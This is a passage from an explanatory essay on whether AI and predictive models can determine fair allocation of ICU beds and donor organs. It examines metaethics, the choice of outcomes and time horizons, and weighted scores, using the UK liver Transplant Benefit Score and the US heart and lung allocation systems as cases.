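If "fair" simply meant "saves the most lives", a forecast of lives saved would be enough to show which allocation was fair. The conclusion would follow by definition, as in Pigden's example that if Fritz is a bachelor, he has no wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) explains the philosopher G. E. Moore's objection to all such definitions. Nobody who understands the word "triangle" wonders whether a triangle has three sides. But someone can know that an allocation saves the most lives and still sensibly wonder whether it is fair, as Taurek did.

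Later philosophers found a weakness in Moore's argument. People could once sensibly wonder whether water was H2O, and it was. Fairness might likewise turn out to be some measurable property, even though we couldn't learn this from the word's definition. But chemists found out what water is by experimenting on it, and it is hard to see what experiment on patient records would show what fairness is.

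Hume's gap means only that the committee must get at least one moral premise from somewhere other than the forecasts. Forecasts still matter, because anyone who wants to save lives needs them. Nor does the gap show that standards are matters of taste. Pigden points out that Hume himself believed in moral truths, which he thought depended on what people would approve of when informed and unbiased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that no set of non-biological premises entails a biological conclusion either, yet biologists can justify their claims.

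### When every plausible standard agrees

A committee does not need to choose between standards that favour the same patient. Suppose one bed is free. One patient is 30, arrived first, and has a 70% chance of survival with the bed and 2% without it. The other is 60, arrived second, and has a 45% chance with the bed and 40% without it. All six rules put the younger patient first, and only a lottery would give the older one a chance at the bed. A tool could identify such cases quickly and leave the committee more time for the rest.

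Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, also looks for agreement between moral theories. Utilitarians and contractualists would both save five people rather than one, and most of the public agrees, so he considers that policy highly plausible. But his own examples show that this agreement breaks down easily. Given a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, both theories favour the younger, who will probably live longer. If the patients are instead 35 and 50 and each would live another 20 years, utilitarians have no reason to prefer either. Harris would treat them equally, because neither has had a fair innings. Savulescu suggests that the 35-year-old may deserve more, having had less life so far.

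The five patients in the table form ten possible pairs, and the six rules do not all agree on the order of any pair. If the committee rejects sickest first, as Persad and colleagues do, and also rejects order of arrival, the other four rules all put A and C ahead of E but disagree about the remaining eight pairs. Even this limited agreement depends on ruling out two standards as implausible, and the committee would need moral reasons to rule them out.

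### When the dispute is about facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the death penalty to show that some moral disputes rest on factual ones, since people who disagree about it often disagree about its effects. Better evidence could end such a dispute without anyone changing their values. Similarly, in triage, Sekulić and colleagues opposed choosing patients by predicted outcome partly because they did not trust the predictions, so reliable predictions might change their minds.

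Better prediction could remove more conflict than the five-step argument suggests. A model that is always right could sort patients into those who will live without a bed, those who will die even with one, and those whom a bed will save. If a bed never kills anyone, a patient's survival gain is the chance that they belong to the last group. The five patients' survival gains add up to 1.33, so the model would identify an average of 1.33 patients whom a bed would save, and the hospital has two beds. If the patients' outcomes are independent, three or more of them would need a bed to survive in only about 10% of such groups. In the other 90%, two beds would be enough to save everyone a bed could save, which would leave little conflict over who should get them.

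No real model comes close to perfect prediction. The best figure that Beil and colleagues reported was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which still means wrong predictions for many patients. Even a perfect model would not settle the hardest cases, in which a bed would save any of three people but there are only two beds. It would also help less with donor organs, because most people on a waiting list would benefit from one.

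Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even among people who had all the relevant facts and reasoned well. How much disagreement is radical is partly an empirical question, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is too early for confident estimates. Research has found that white Americans in the South are more willing than those in the North to accept violence in response to an insult. This may be a radical disagreement, since it does not seem to come from ignorance of any fact, though more careful reflection might remove it. In triage, the disagreement over Savulescu's 35-year-old and 50-year-old may also be radical. He specifies how long each will live, so a poor forecast cannot explain the dispute. It might still be due to poor reasoning, which a better predictive model would not correct.

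### Weighing many values at once

Wu, Reis and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim for AI in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to assist the ethical and science-based distribution*. They worked at the World Health Organization and wanted to use AI in sharing out COVID-19 vaccines. The organization's principles for the pandemic included equality, utility, and priority for the worst off and for people whose job is to help others, but experts disagreed about how to interpret such values. Wu, Reis and colleagues propose that AI could get past the disagreement by making sense of thousands of variables, "including contradictory elements". They argue that AI could find the best option available, which they call "extreme rationality", whereas people usually settle for one that is good enough.

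An optimiser can do part of this. Suppose the committee cares about both lives and life-years but cannot agree on how much each matters. There are ten ways to give two beds to five patients. Giving them to A and B produces more expected survivors and more life-years than eight of the other nine ways, so the optimiser can discard those eight without knowing the weights. It cannot discard giving them to B and D, which produces slightly more expected survivors than A and B but fewer life-years. Someone must define "best" before the optimiser can choose between these two pairs. Wu and colleagues seem to accept this when they insist on a fair process for weighing the values, but they do not explain how more variables would supply the weights.

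More data can resolve a contradiction between two forecasts, because at least one of them must be wrong. Queloz (2025) explains in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* why a conflict between values may be different. Facts are consistent and often imply one another, so a detective can catch a lying witness by comparing the story with what else is known. A language model could in principle use the same connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. But value pluralists, who believe in several distinct values with no common unit, doubt that truths about values fit together in this way. A has a claim to the bed because A has more years to lose, and D has a claim because a bed is more likely to save D. If both claims are sound, correcting errors will not resolve the conflict between them.

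This does not make the choice between A and D arbitrary. Queloz notes that people can have good reasons to put one value above another in a particular case even when the values have no common unit. He thinks such judgments leave more of the deliberation to people.

Wu and colleagues also describe how an algorithm Stanford University used to allocate COVID-19 vaccines favoured senior staff, many of whom were working remotely. Only 5 of more than 1,300 resident doctors working in person were offered a vaccine. The paper's remedies for such risks include involving health experts, checking the data and not deferring too readily to the computer. These are sensible, but people could recognise the result as a failure only because they already believed that doctors who saw patients should come before colleagues at home.

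### If there are moral truths to find

A system that reasons could look for a standard the way a philosopher does, by making arguments and testing them against objections. The five-step argument does not rule this out, because such a system can consider moral premises as well as factual ones. Whether it could find the right standard depends on what makes a moral claim true, if anything does.

Moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them are true. Many add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger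 argues that people already know things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution gave humans this ability without selecting for philosophical skill, so developers who deliberately train AI for that skill might do better.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes the main obstacle, which is that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent, and consistent beliefs can all be wrong if they start from a wrong assumption. A system that assumes only life-years matter could develop a coherent standard and never discover that it had left something out. To deal with this, Carl Shulman proposes, as the essay reports, that developers build several systems that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those systems about ethics. If very different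 systems agreed, that would be evidence that they were right.

The proposal is reasonable, but the evidence would be weaker than it sounds. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a system good at forecasting may not be good at choosing its moral starting points. Systems that have learned from much the same human writing may also agree because they share its assumptions. A writer on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) is more pessimistic, saying that philosophers have not converged on any significant question in millennia. Parfit thought it was too early to give up, because people had only recently begun doing moral philosophy without religious constraints.

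The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017) defines constructivism as the view that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. This view could give prediction a larger role, because a model might be able to forecast what people would agree to. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a similar system for kidney transplants, which would predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. But the paper treats these judgments only as evidence of what is right, and its authors accept that no survey can show which features of patients should count.

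A constructivist who wanted to use such a system would first have to set the conditions under which the agents choose. Suppose the agents know that they will be one of the five patients, but not which one. If the hospital ranks patients by survival gain, each agent has a 46% chance of surviving, and the beds add an average of 2.0 expected years to each life. If it ranks them by life-years gained, the figures are 44% and 3.0 years. Agents who mainly want to survive the emergency would choose the first rule, while those who want as many years as possible would choose the second. Rationality alone doesn't seem to determine which of these they should want, and constructivists disagree about the right point of view.

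Expressivists deny that there is anything to discover. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, they think moral claims get their meaning from the attitudes they express, and that these attitudes are not beliefs. On this view, two committee members who disagree about whether the young should come first are like two people who want incompatible things. An AI tool could still influence them, and perhaps bring them to agree, by describing a consequence they had not imagined or by pointing out that they approve of something in one case and condemn it in another. Expressivists could then call the agreed standard "true", but many would mean only that they endorse it.

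Scholars also dispute whether today's language models reason about morality at all. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says that an AI system has its own ethics only if it can derive its own principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu argues that current models cannot derive principles because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next word. This reason is weak because, as Queloz observes, knowing what a model is trained to do reveals little about how it learns to do it.

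Test results are more encouraging. When *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked leading models what a good analysis of a moral case should cover, their lists included 83–89% of the considerations that people had listed. A committee could use such a model to check for considerations it had overlooked. But a list of considerations does not determine which should prevail. *Position* (2026) also points out that most tests measure whether a model's answers match human values, and few examine whether it applies moral principles correctly.

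### The comparison with mathematical proof

In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that had long defeated mathematicians, so they might also find a fair standard where people have failed. But those systems worked from axioms, or starting assumptions, that mathematicians already accepted, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so even someone who does not understand it can trust the result. Moral problems rarely have agreed starting assumptions or answers that can be checked this way. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning for language models, grades the reasoning instead of the final answer because moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. It found that models' results on existing tests of mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they would do.

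Principles that almost everyone accepts could perhaps serve as axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral realism considers some candidates, such as treating people with respect and promoting human welfare, and finds them too abstract to justify most particular judgments. More precise principles tend to conflict. Suppose a committee wants each bed to go where it most increases the expected number of survivors, and also wants everyone who could benefit to have an equal chance. If B and E both need the last bed, the first principle gives it to B and the second requires a coin toss. A computer could prove that no rule satisfies both principles when survival gains differ, but the committee would still have to decide which principle to give up.

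Mathematicians sometimes disagree about axioms too, but they can more easily live with the disagreement. Euclid's parallel postulate is true in one geometry and false in another, and mathematicians study both. A hospital cannot give one bed to A under one standard and to D under another. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, calls such pluralism about norms "peculiarly unsatisfactory" and argues that even normative facts do not settle practical questions. There might be one set of truths about fairness as saving lives and another about fairness as saving years, and a committee could know all of them and still have to decide what to do.

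There is also no obvious substitute for the proof checker. The closest is testing a principle against judgments about particular cases, as Persad and colleagues did when they rejected strict priority to the youngest because it would put a baby before a 20-year-old. Some realists compare this with the way scientists test theories against observations. It is a real test, but it does not always give a single answer. When a principle and a judgment conflict, either can be revised, and Savulescu, who recommends a version of the method that includes the public's views, admits that it is unclear how to choose between them. Two careful people could therefore reach different standards, and no program could show which of them had made a mistake.

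A language model might produce an argument for one standard that every member of the committee finds convincing. If they understand and accept its premises and can follow each step, they have the same reason to adopt the standard as if a colleague had made the argument. Readers can assess Taurek's case for tossing a coin, for example, without knowing who he was. A model might cover far more cases and objections than any ethicist, and it might also produce a fluent argument for a bad standard in seconds, but these are differences of degree.

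Committee members who cannot follow the argument might instead accept its conclusion on trust. In mathematics a proof checker can justify that trust, but in ethics the committee would have to rely on the system's record of getting moral questions right, and nobody can compile such a record without already knowing the right answers. This could become a wider problem, because Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

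The claim that a tool can only apply a standard people have chosen is therefore strong for predictive models and for optimisers built on them. Even a constructivist would have to specify the conditions of agreement before a model could forecast what people would agree to. The claim is weaker for systems that give reasons, because such a system might propose a standard no one had considered and offer good arguments for it. The committee could examine that proposal as it would one from an ethicist.

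## Choosing the outcome the tool predicts

Anyone who builds a predictive model has to choose which outcome it predicts and over what period. Either choice can determine which patients get priority, even if the committee never discusses it.

Suppose the committee with two beds and five patients wants to save as many life-years as possible, but the hospital's records follow patients for only five years, so the developer counts only the years within that period. Saving A, who is 30, now counts as 5 years instead of 45, and saving B, who is 72, as 5 instead of 10. Multiplying the years counted by each patient's survival gain gives 1.0 life-years for A, 3.0 for B and 1.5 for D, who is 60. The beds go to B and D, the same pair the committee would have picked to save the most lives. A would get a bed only if the developer counted more than 21 years. The software could therefore be choosing patients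 to maximize lives saved, even though the committee's written policy is to maximize life-years.

The time horizon also matters when a tool predicts death. Harris's imagined patient, who has terminal cancer and about six months to live, counts as a survivor if the target is death within 90 days and as a death if the target is death within a year. The 90-day target fits Harris's view that this patient has as strong a claim to rescue as anyone else, while using the one-year target means treating that claim as weaker.

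A tool that predicts survival with a bed can rank patients by prognosis, but not by how much a bed would improve their chance of survival. It would put C first and would not show that C would probably recover even without a bed. Death is a convenient outcome to predict because hospitals record it more reliably than pain or exhaustion, but a tool that predicts only death leaves out the benefit of relieving pain, exhaustion or other suffering.

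### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

No hospital record shows a patient's survival gain, because each patient either gets the bed or goes without. If B gets a bed and lives, nobody can observe whether B would have died on an ordinary ward. Statisticians call the outcome that did not happen the counterfactual, and they estimate it from similar patients who received different treatment. Assigning beds by lottery would make the treated and untreated groups comparable, apart from differences due to chance. But doctors normally choose who gets treatment, so the two groups may differ in ways the records do not show.

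Past decisions to stop treatment can make the treatment look less useful than it is. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same severe illness. Doctors expect most of them to die, so they withdraw life support from 80, who all die, and keep treating the other 20, of whom 8 survive. A model trained on these records forecasts an 8% chance of survival, although 40% of the patients who received full treatment lived. Full treatment may have saved less than 40% of the other 80, since the doctors probably kept treating the strongest patients. If all 100 had received full treatment, anywhere from 8 to 88 might have survived.

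Records from hospitals that treated such patients for longer could narrow that range, but more records from hospitals that made the same decisions would not. If a hospital uses the 8% forecast to refuse beds, those patients will die, and their deaths will seem to confirm the forecast when someone retrains the model.

The forecast without treatment can also be wrong, as when surgeons give transplants to the sickest people on a waiting list. Suppose 50 heart candidates each have a 60% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, and another 50 have a 10% risk. With no transplants, 35 of the 100 would die. But surgeons immediately give transplants to 40 people from the sicker group. Of the remaining 60, about 11 die, or 18%. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups would therefore estimate the risk of waiting at about half its true level.

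Lyden, White and Parker correct for this in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation* by giving extra weight to untreated patients who resemble those who received transplants. In the example, only one in five of the sicker group stayed untreated, so each of those ten patients counts five times. Their 6 deaths become 30, and the total is 35 out of 100 again. The correction fails if surgeons transplanted everyone in the sicker group, or if they recognised the sicker patients by something nobody recorded.

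### The British liver score

Since 20 March 2018, Britain has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by how much survival they are expected to gain from a transplant. Before that, donor livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose a patient by estimated need. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, traces the change to a working group formed in November 2013. The group had to recommend the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

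Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how statisticians compared the options. They used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then took patients whom neither model had seen and simulated who would have received each liver under three scores. The first used only survival on the list, which amounts to treating the sickest first. The second used only survival after a transplant, or prognosis. The third, the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), combined the two:

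TBS = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant, both counted over the next five years

Each model produces a curve showing the chance that the patient is still alive on each day, and the expected number of days alive is the area under that curve over five years (1,826 days). If a patient had a 50% chance of dying at once and a 50% chance of surviving all five years, the expected number would be 913 days. The forecast with a transplant also depends on the donor, so a patient's score can change from one liver to the next.

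In the simulation, the TBS performed best on deaths on the list and years of life. The simulation tested how well each of the three scores served aims that people had already chosen. If the working group had been asked to equalise waiting times, another score might have performed best on the same data.

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Both findings compare one period with another, so other changes in liver care may explain part of the improvement. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers a longer period, reports that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on when they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The improvement therefore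 did not hold in every year, though COVID-19 disrupted part of this period.

The models have also produced results that were hard to defend under any standard. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues reported implausible output from the algorithm. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites the letter when discussing an unintended consequence for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. The transplant service adjusted the algorithm to fix this, but in April 2025 the organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

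Cancer is difficult for such models because a patient can have a dangerous tumour in a liver that otherwise works well, so blood tests may suggest a long life without a transplant. If the tumour grows too large, doctors take the patient off the list, and a model that counts only deaths on the list would miss the death that follows.

People can also overrule a model that predicts well. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, the transplant service stopped factoring being in hospital into the scores of patients without cancer, even though it had been statistically significant. A committee can have good reasons to ignore a useful predictor, for instance if hospitals could raise patients' scores by admitting them.

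### Why older patients score higher

PSC Support also quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues on how the score treats age. They started from 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease assessed at an Edinburgh transplant unit since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these records with representative synthetic data and calculated the scores that patients of different ages would receive. UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity. All the figures in the table are medians.

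| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups had equally severe liver disease, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of this difference comes from forecast survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Forecast survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because the forecast is capped at five years (1,826 days) and both groups are expected to live for most of that time. For these two groups, the score that the working group adopted to combine need with benefit therefore works almost like a sickest-first rule.

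Attia and colleagues calculated that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even if their disease was too mild to qualify for the list. Many younger patients would need a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to expect one. American and continental European scores did not favour older patients in this way.

An older person may be in more danger than a younger one with the same liver disease. If so, the forecast for them without a transplant is right, and the dispute is about how many years should count. Attia and colleagues also suspect that biases in the waiting-list data make the forecasts less accurate, and better data could settle that part of the dispute.

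In a hypothetical example, a younger patient would live about 2.4 years without a transplant and an older patient about 0.7 years, the medians shown in the table. With a transplant, the younger patient would live 25 years and the older one 12. The TBS counts only the first five years for each, so their gains are 2.6 and 4.3 years and the older patient comes first. Without the cap, the gains are about 22.6 and 11.3 years, and the younger patient comes first.

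Raising the cap to ten years would not change the order in this example. Each patient's gain would rise by five years, and the older one would stay ahead until the cap reached about 13.6 years. A committee that wants to count most of a young person's future therefore needs a much higher cap, which requires forecasts based on patients who had their transplants long ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

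The uncapped gain of 22.6 years may be too high, because the 861 days come from a forecast that also stops at five years, and some younger patients would live longer than that without a transplant. But the older patient would come first again only if the figure were more than 11 years too high.

The TBS also leaves out how well people live while they wait. One patient in the charities' statement waited over three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had planned suicide. Suppose a day of such illness counts as half a healthy day. A transplant then gains half a day for each day the patient would have lived without it, in addition to the days it adds. With the median forecasts in the table, a younger patient's gain rises from 712 days to about 1,143, and an older patient's from 1,336 to about 1,468. The older patient still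 comes first, but the gap shrinks by almost half.

The scheme already makes some allowance for patients whose main problem is not the risk of death. One patient in the statement was listed for an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible, and waited on a separate "variant syndrome" list. The scheme randomly assigns about one in ten of the livers for non-emergency adult patients to that list. A survival model could not have set this share, because such a model measures these patients' need badly.

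### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's aims as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues defend the scheme by citing its results from the first two years. A further defence is that death rates on the list became more equal across ages as livers moved from younger to older patients. These are real achievements, but they do not answer the complaint about the horizon, because none of these figures includes a year of life that a 30-year-old would have had at 50.

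The patient organisations accept that fewer people now die while waiting. In April 2025 they asked the service to publish the calculation in a form patients could understand, have it peer reviewed, include quality of life in it, and reconsider both the weight given to age and the five-year cap. They attribute the cap to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. If they are right, Britain adopted a five-year standard partly because its records could not support a longer one.

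The service was already reviewing the scheme. British Liver Trust, a patient charity, said the review would decide whether to keep or change the scheme and would send its recommendations to senior managers at the transplant service. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, described the draft recommendations in *NLOS*, its response from September 2025. The reviewers proposed a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They said the score should not use age as an unadjusted variable. They also proposed an appeals process, extra points for patients with certain diagnoses, and a calculator for people to work out their own priority.

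Ranking patients by need instead of survival gain would change the standard itself, and people would still have to choose which outcome the tool should predict. The reviewers held that the risk of death does not fully capture need, but they acknowledged that no validated tool measures quality of life in these patients. Until someone develops one, a model of need will probably have to rely mostly on death and blood tests. If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same test results, removing age from the model will make its forecasts of death less accurate. A committee may reasonably accept that loss to give age less influence on who gets a liver, but it would have to justify the choice on grounds other than accuracy.

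Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written both critiques by Attia and colleagues. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were helping to evaluate and carry out the changes. In July 2026 the service's website still described the TBS as the scoring system in use. Patients have some reason to expect a long wait, since PSC Support complained that the service had gone more than five years without making adjustments it had already agreed to.

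### The American heart score

In the United States, researchers are trying to improve heart allocation by making better predictions while keeping urgency as the standard. Candidates' places in the six current tiers, called statuses, depend largely on their current treatment, so a doctor can raise a patient's priority by choosing a more intensive device.

In *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024) used records of 16,905 candidates to build an alternative, the US candidate risk score. It combines blood tests with the use of certain heart devices to predict death within six weeks. It ranked pairs of candidates correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the six tiers, and a plain regression predicted as well as machine learning. William Parker, the paper's senior author, says in UChicago Medicine's *Updating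 allocation algorithms could help donor hearts reach the transplant patients* that the goal is "to identify the sickest patients".

Doctors who think a tier understates a patient's danger can request an exception. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* that 38.6% of candidates used such requests between 2018 and 2024, and that review boards rejected fewer than 5% of the requests. The researchers applied the new score to candidates in the top two tiers. In the first tier, 33% of those with exceptions scored below 40 out of 50, compared with 2% of those who met the ordinary criteria. In the second tier, the figures were 41% and 19%. Fatma and colleagues conclude that many exceptions went to people whose need was not especially urgent.

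That conclusion is plausible, but the gap in the first tier is partly due to the score adding points for ECMO and some other temporary heart support. Of the first-tier candidates without exceptions, 72% were on ECMO, compared with 5% of those with exceptions. The score is also less accurate in the top two tiers, where it ranked pairs of exception candidates correctly only 68% of the time. Because the score counts devices, doctors' choice of treatment can still affect priority, though less than under the tiers.

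Ranking candidates by urgency also requires choosing which outcome to predict. In their revised version of the score, Lyden and colleagues count both deaths and cases where doctors removed a candidate from the list because their condition had deteriorated. Of the 1,688 events in their training data, 923 were removals and 765 were deaths, so the original target of deaths alone would have missed more than half. The new target probably captures danger better, since many people who become too ill for a transplant die soon afterwards. However, it also makes the forecast depend on when doctors decide that someone is too ill.

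The period over which a tool predicts death can change who counts as most urgent. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* tests forecasts of death within six months instead of six weeks. Suppose one candidate has a 12% risk of dying within six weeks and a 15% risk within six months, while another has risks of 6% and 30%. The first candidate is more urgent over six weeks but less urgent over six months. Six weeks makes sense if the first candidate will die before another heart arrives and the second can wait for one. If hearts are so scarce that the second may never get another offer, six months may be the better choice.

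Some researchers want to change the standard as well. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) quotes investigators who studied children's heart transplants and concluded that deaths on the waiting list should no longer be the only consideration, and that outcomes after the transplant should count too. A more accurate urgency score would not meet their objection, because even one that forecast every death on the list correctly could give a heart to someone who would die soon after the operation, ahead of someone who would live with it for decades.

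## Setting weights between principles

Researchers who want heart allocation to count both survival after a transplant and deaths on the waiting list must combine two principles. The usual method is a score that turns each principle into a number and multiplies it by a weight, which sets how much that principle counts relative to the others.

Suppose the committee with two beds and five patients wants to save lives but also to favour the young. It could rank the patients by this score, where w is a weight between 0 and 1:

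score = w × (survival gain ÷ 0.60) + (1 − w) × youth

youth = (72 − age) ÷ 42

The divisions put the two principles on comparable scales. B, who has the largest survival gain, gets 1 for that principle, and A, the youngest, gets 1 for youth.

| Patient | Survival gain ÷ 0.60 | Youth | Score if w = 0.3 | Score if w = 0.7 | Score if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
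| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Who gets the beds | | | A and C | A and B | B and D |

With the same forecasts, the beds go to A and C if the weight w is below about 0.46, to A and B if it is between 0.46 and 0.81, and to B and D if it is higher.

A weight sets the exchange rate between two principles, here survival gain and youth. When w is 0.46, B and C tie because C being 27 years younger offsets B's extra 45 percentage points of survival gain, so each year counts for about 1.7 points. When w is 0.81, A and D tie because 30 years offset 10 points, so each year counts for a third of a point. Few people could say whether w should be 0.7 or 0.9. They may find it easier to say how much survival gain they would give up to treat someone a year younger. An answer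 of 0.6 of a point corresponds to a w of 0.7, and 0.16 of a point to a w of 0.9.

The exchange rate also depends on the scales. Suppose w is 0.8, so that A and B get the beds, and then a 90-year-old arrives who could not be helped by a bed. If the software stretches the youth scale to run from 30 to 90, each year of age counts for less, and A's bed goes to D. A committee can prevent this by fixing the scales in advance.

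### The American lung score

The United States has ranked lung transplant candidates by a weighted score since 9 March 2023. Miller and Alcorn (2021) describe this score in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Each component has a fixed rating scale from 0 to 100, and the weighted ratings add up to at most 100 points.

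| Component | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a donor hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency: being near the donor | 10 | 15 |

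In the original score, a child got 20 points for being a child, while an adult likely to die within a day could get 25 for urgency. The shape of each rating scale matters too. Points for survival after a transplant rise evenly with each expected day, but points for urgency rise faster as death gets closer. The committee that designed the score reasoned that losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining chance of an offer for someone with four days left, but only 1% for someone with 100 days.

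To choose the weights, staff first estimated the weights implied by the old rules, which sorted candidates into 36 classes. Under those rules, a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a healthier one 249 miles away. Closeness accounted for 81% of priority for adult donors' lungs, and medical need and benefit together for only 10%. Staff then invited patients, clinicians and the public to compare the components in pairs and say how much more important one was than the other. The 196 people who responded put about a quarter of the weight on each of the two survival measures, 20% on children and 10% on efficiency.

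The committee did the same exercise, and in October 2020 staff converted all three sets of weights into exchange rates. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) records the results.

| One day less to live on the waiting list counts as much as | Old rules | Committee | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| this many extra days alive after a transplant | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| being this many nautical miles nearer the donor | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |

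One committee member found the distances unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. This is a serious weakness of the method, because people who call one thing "more important" may not accept the trade-offs their answers imply. In an informal poll, 13 of 15 members put priority for children above medical urgency. One member used a familiar argument to defend giving lungs to a 14-year-old over a 50-year-old who might live longer, saying the older patient had already had 50 years.

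The committee used the survey as a guide but departed from it in places. The public favoured a weight of about 12% for people who had once donated an organ, and the committee gave them 5%, partly because such candidates are very rare. It also lengthened the forecast of survival after a transplant from one year to five, while keeping its weight equal to that of urgency. Equal weight therefore no longer meant what it had in the survey. If both scales cover their full periods, a day after the transplant is now worth on average about a fifth of a day on the waiting list, whereas the public had valued the two about equally. This doesn't necessarily give survival after a transplant less influence, because candidates differ by more days over five years than over one.

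### The trade-off curve

An optimiser can show a committee what outcomes its chosen weights would produce. For the lung score, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied machine learning to the output of a simulator that replays past donors and patients under different rules. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes the aim as letting policymakers explore the efficient frontier. This frontier, or trade-off curve, contains the policies left after the program discards every policy that another matches or beats on every outcome. Along the curve, a committee can improve one outcome only by making another worse.

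Some of the MIT results narrowed the choice of weights. Raising the weight for children above 20% hardly increased their transplants, and a weight above 10% for blood type risked leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B. The weight for distance, however, involved a trade-off. Miller and Alcorn report these simulations, in which urgency and survival after a transplant have equal weight except where the table lists different weights.

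| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within two years of a transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 10%, with urgency counting double | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

The simulator estimates that cutting the weight on efficiency from 20% to 15% avoids 11 deaths on the list and adds 47 miles to the median journey. Cutting it again to 10% avoids another 9 deaths and adds 70 miles. The committee had to decide whether avoiding those deaths justified the longer journeys, and it chose 10%. It also gave the two survival measures equal weight because it wanted the best combined survival before and after transplants, although doubling the weight on urgency gave fewer deaths on the list.

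The curve's accuracy depends on the simulator that produced it. The modelling suggested that a 5% weight would best even out access between blood types. But the network changed the blood type scale on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the score took effect, as HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* notes. The committee was still discussing poor access for type O candidates two years later, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). Short candidates and women did gain better access, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports, but lungs also travelled further.

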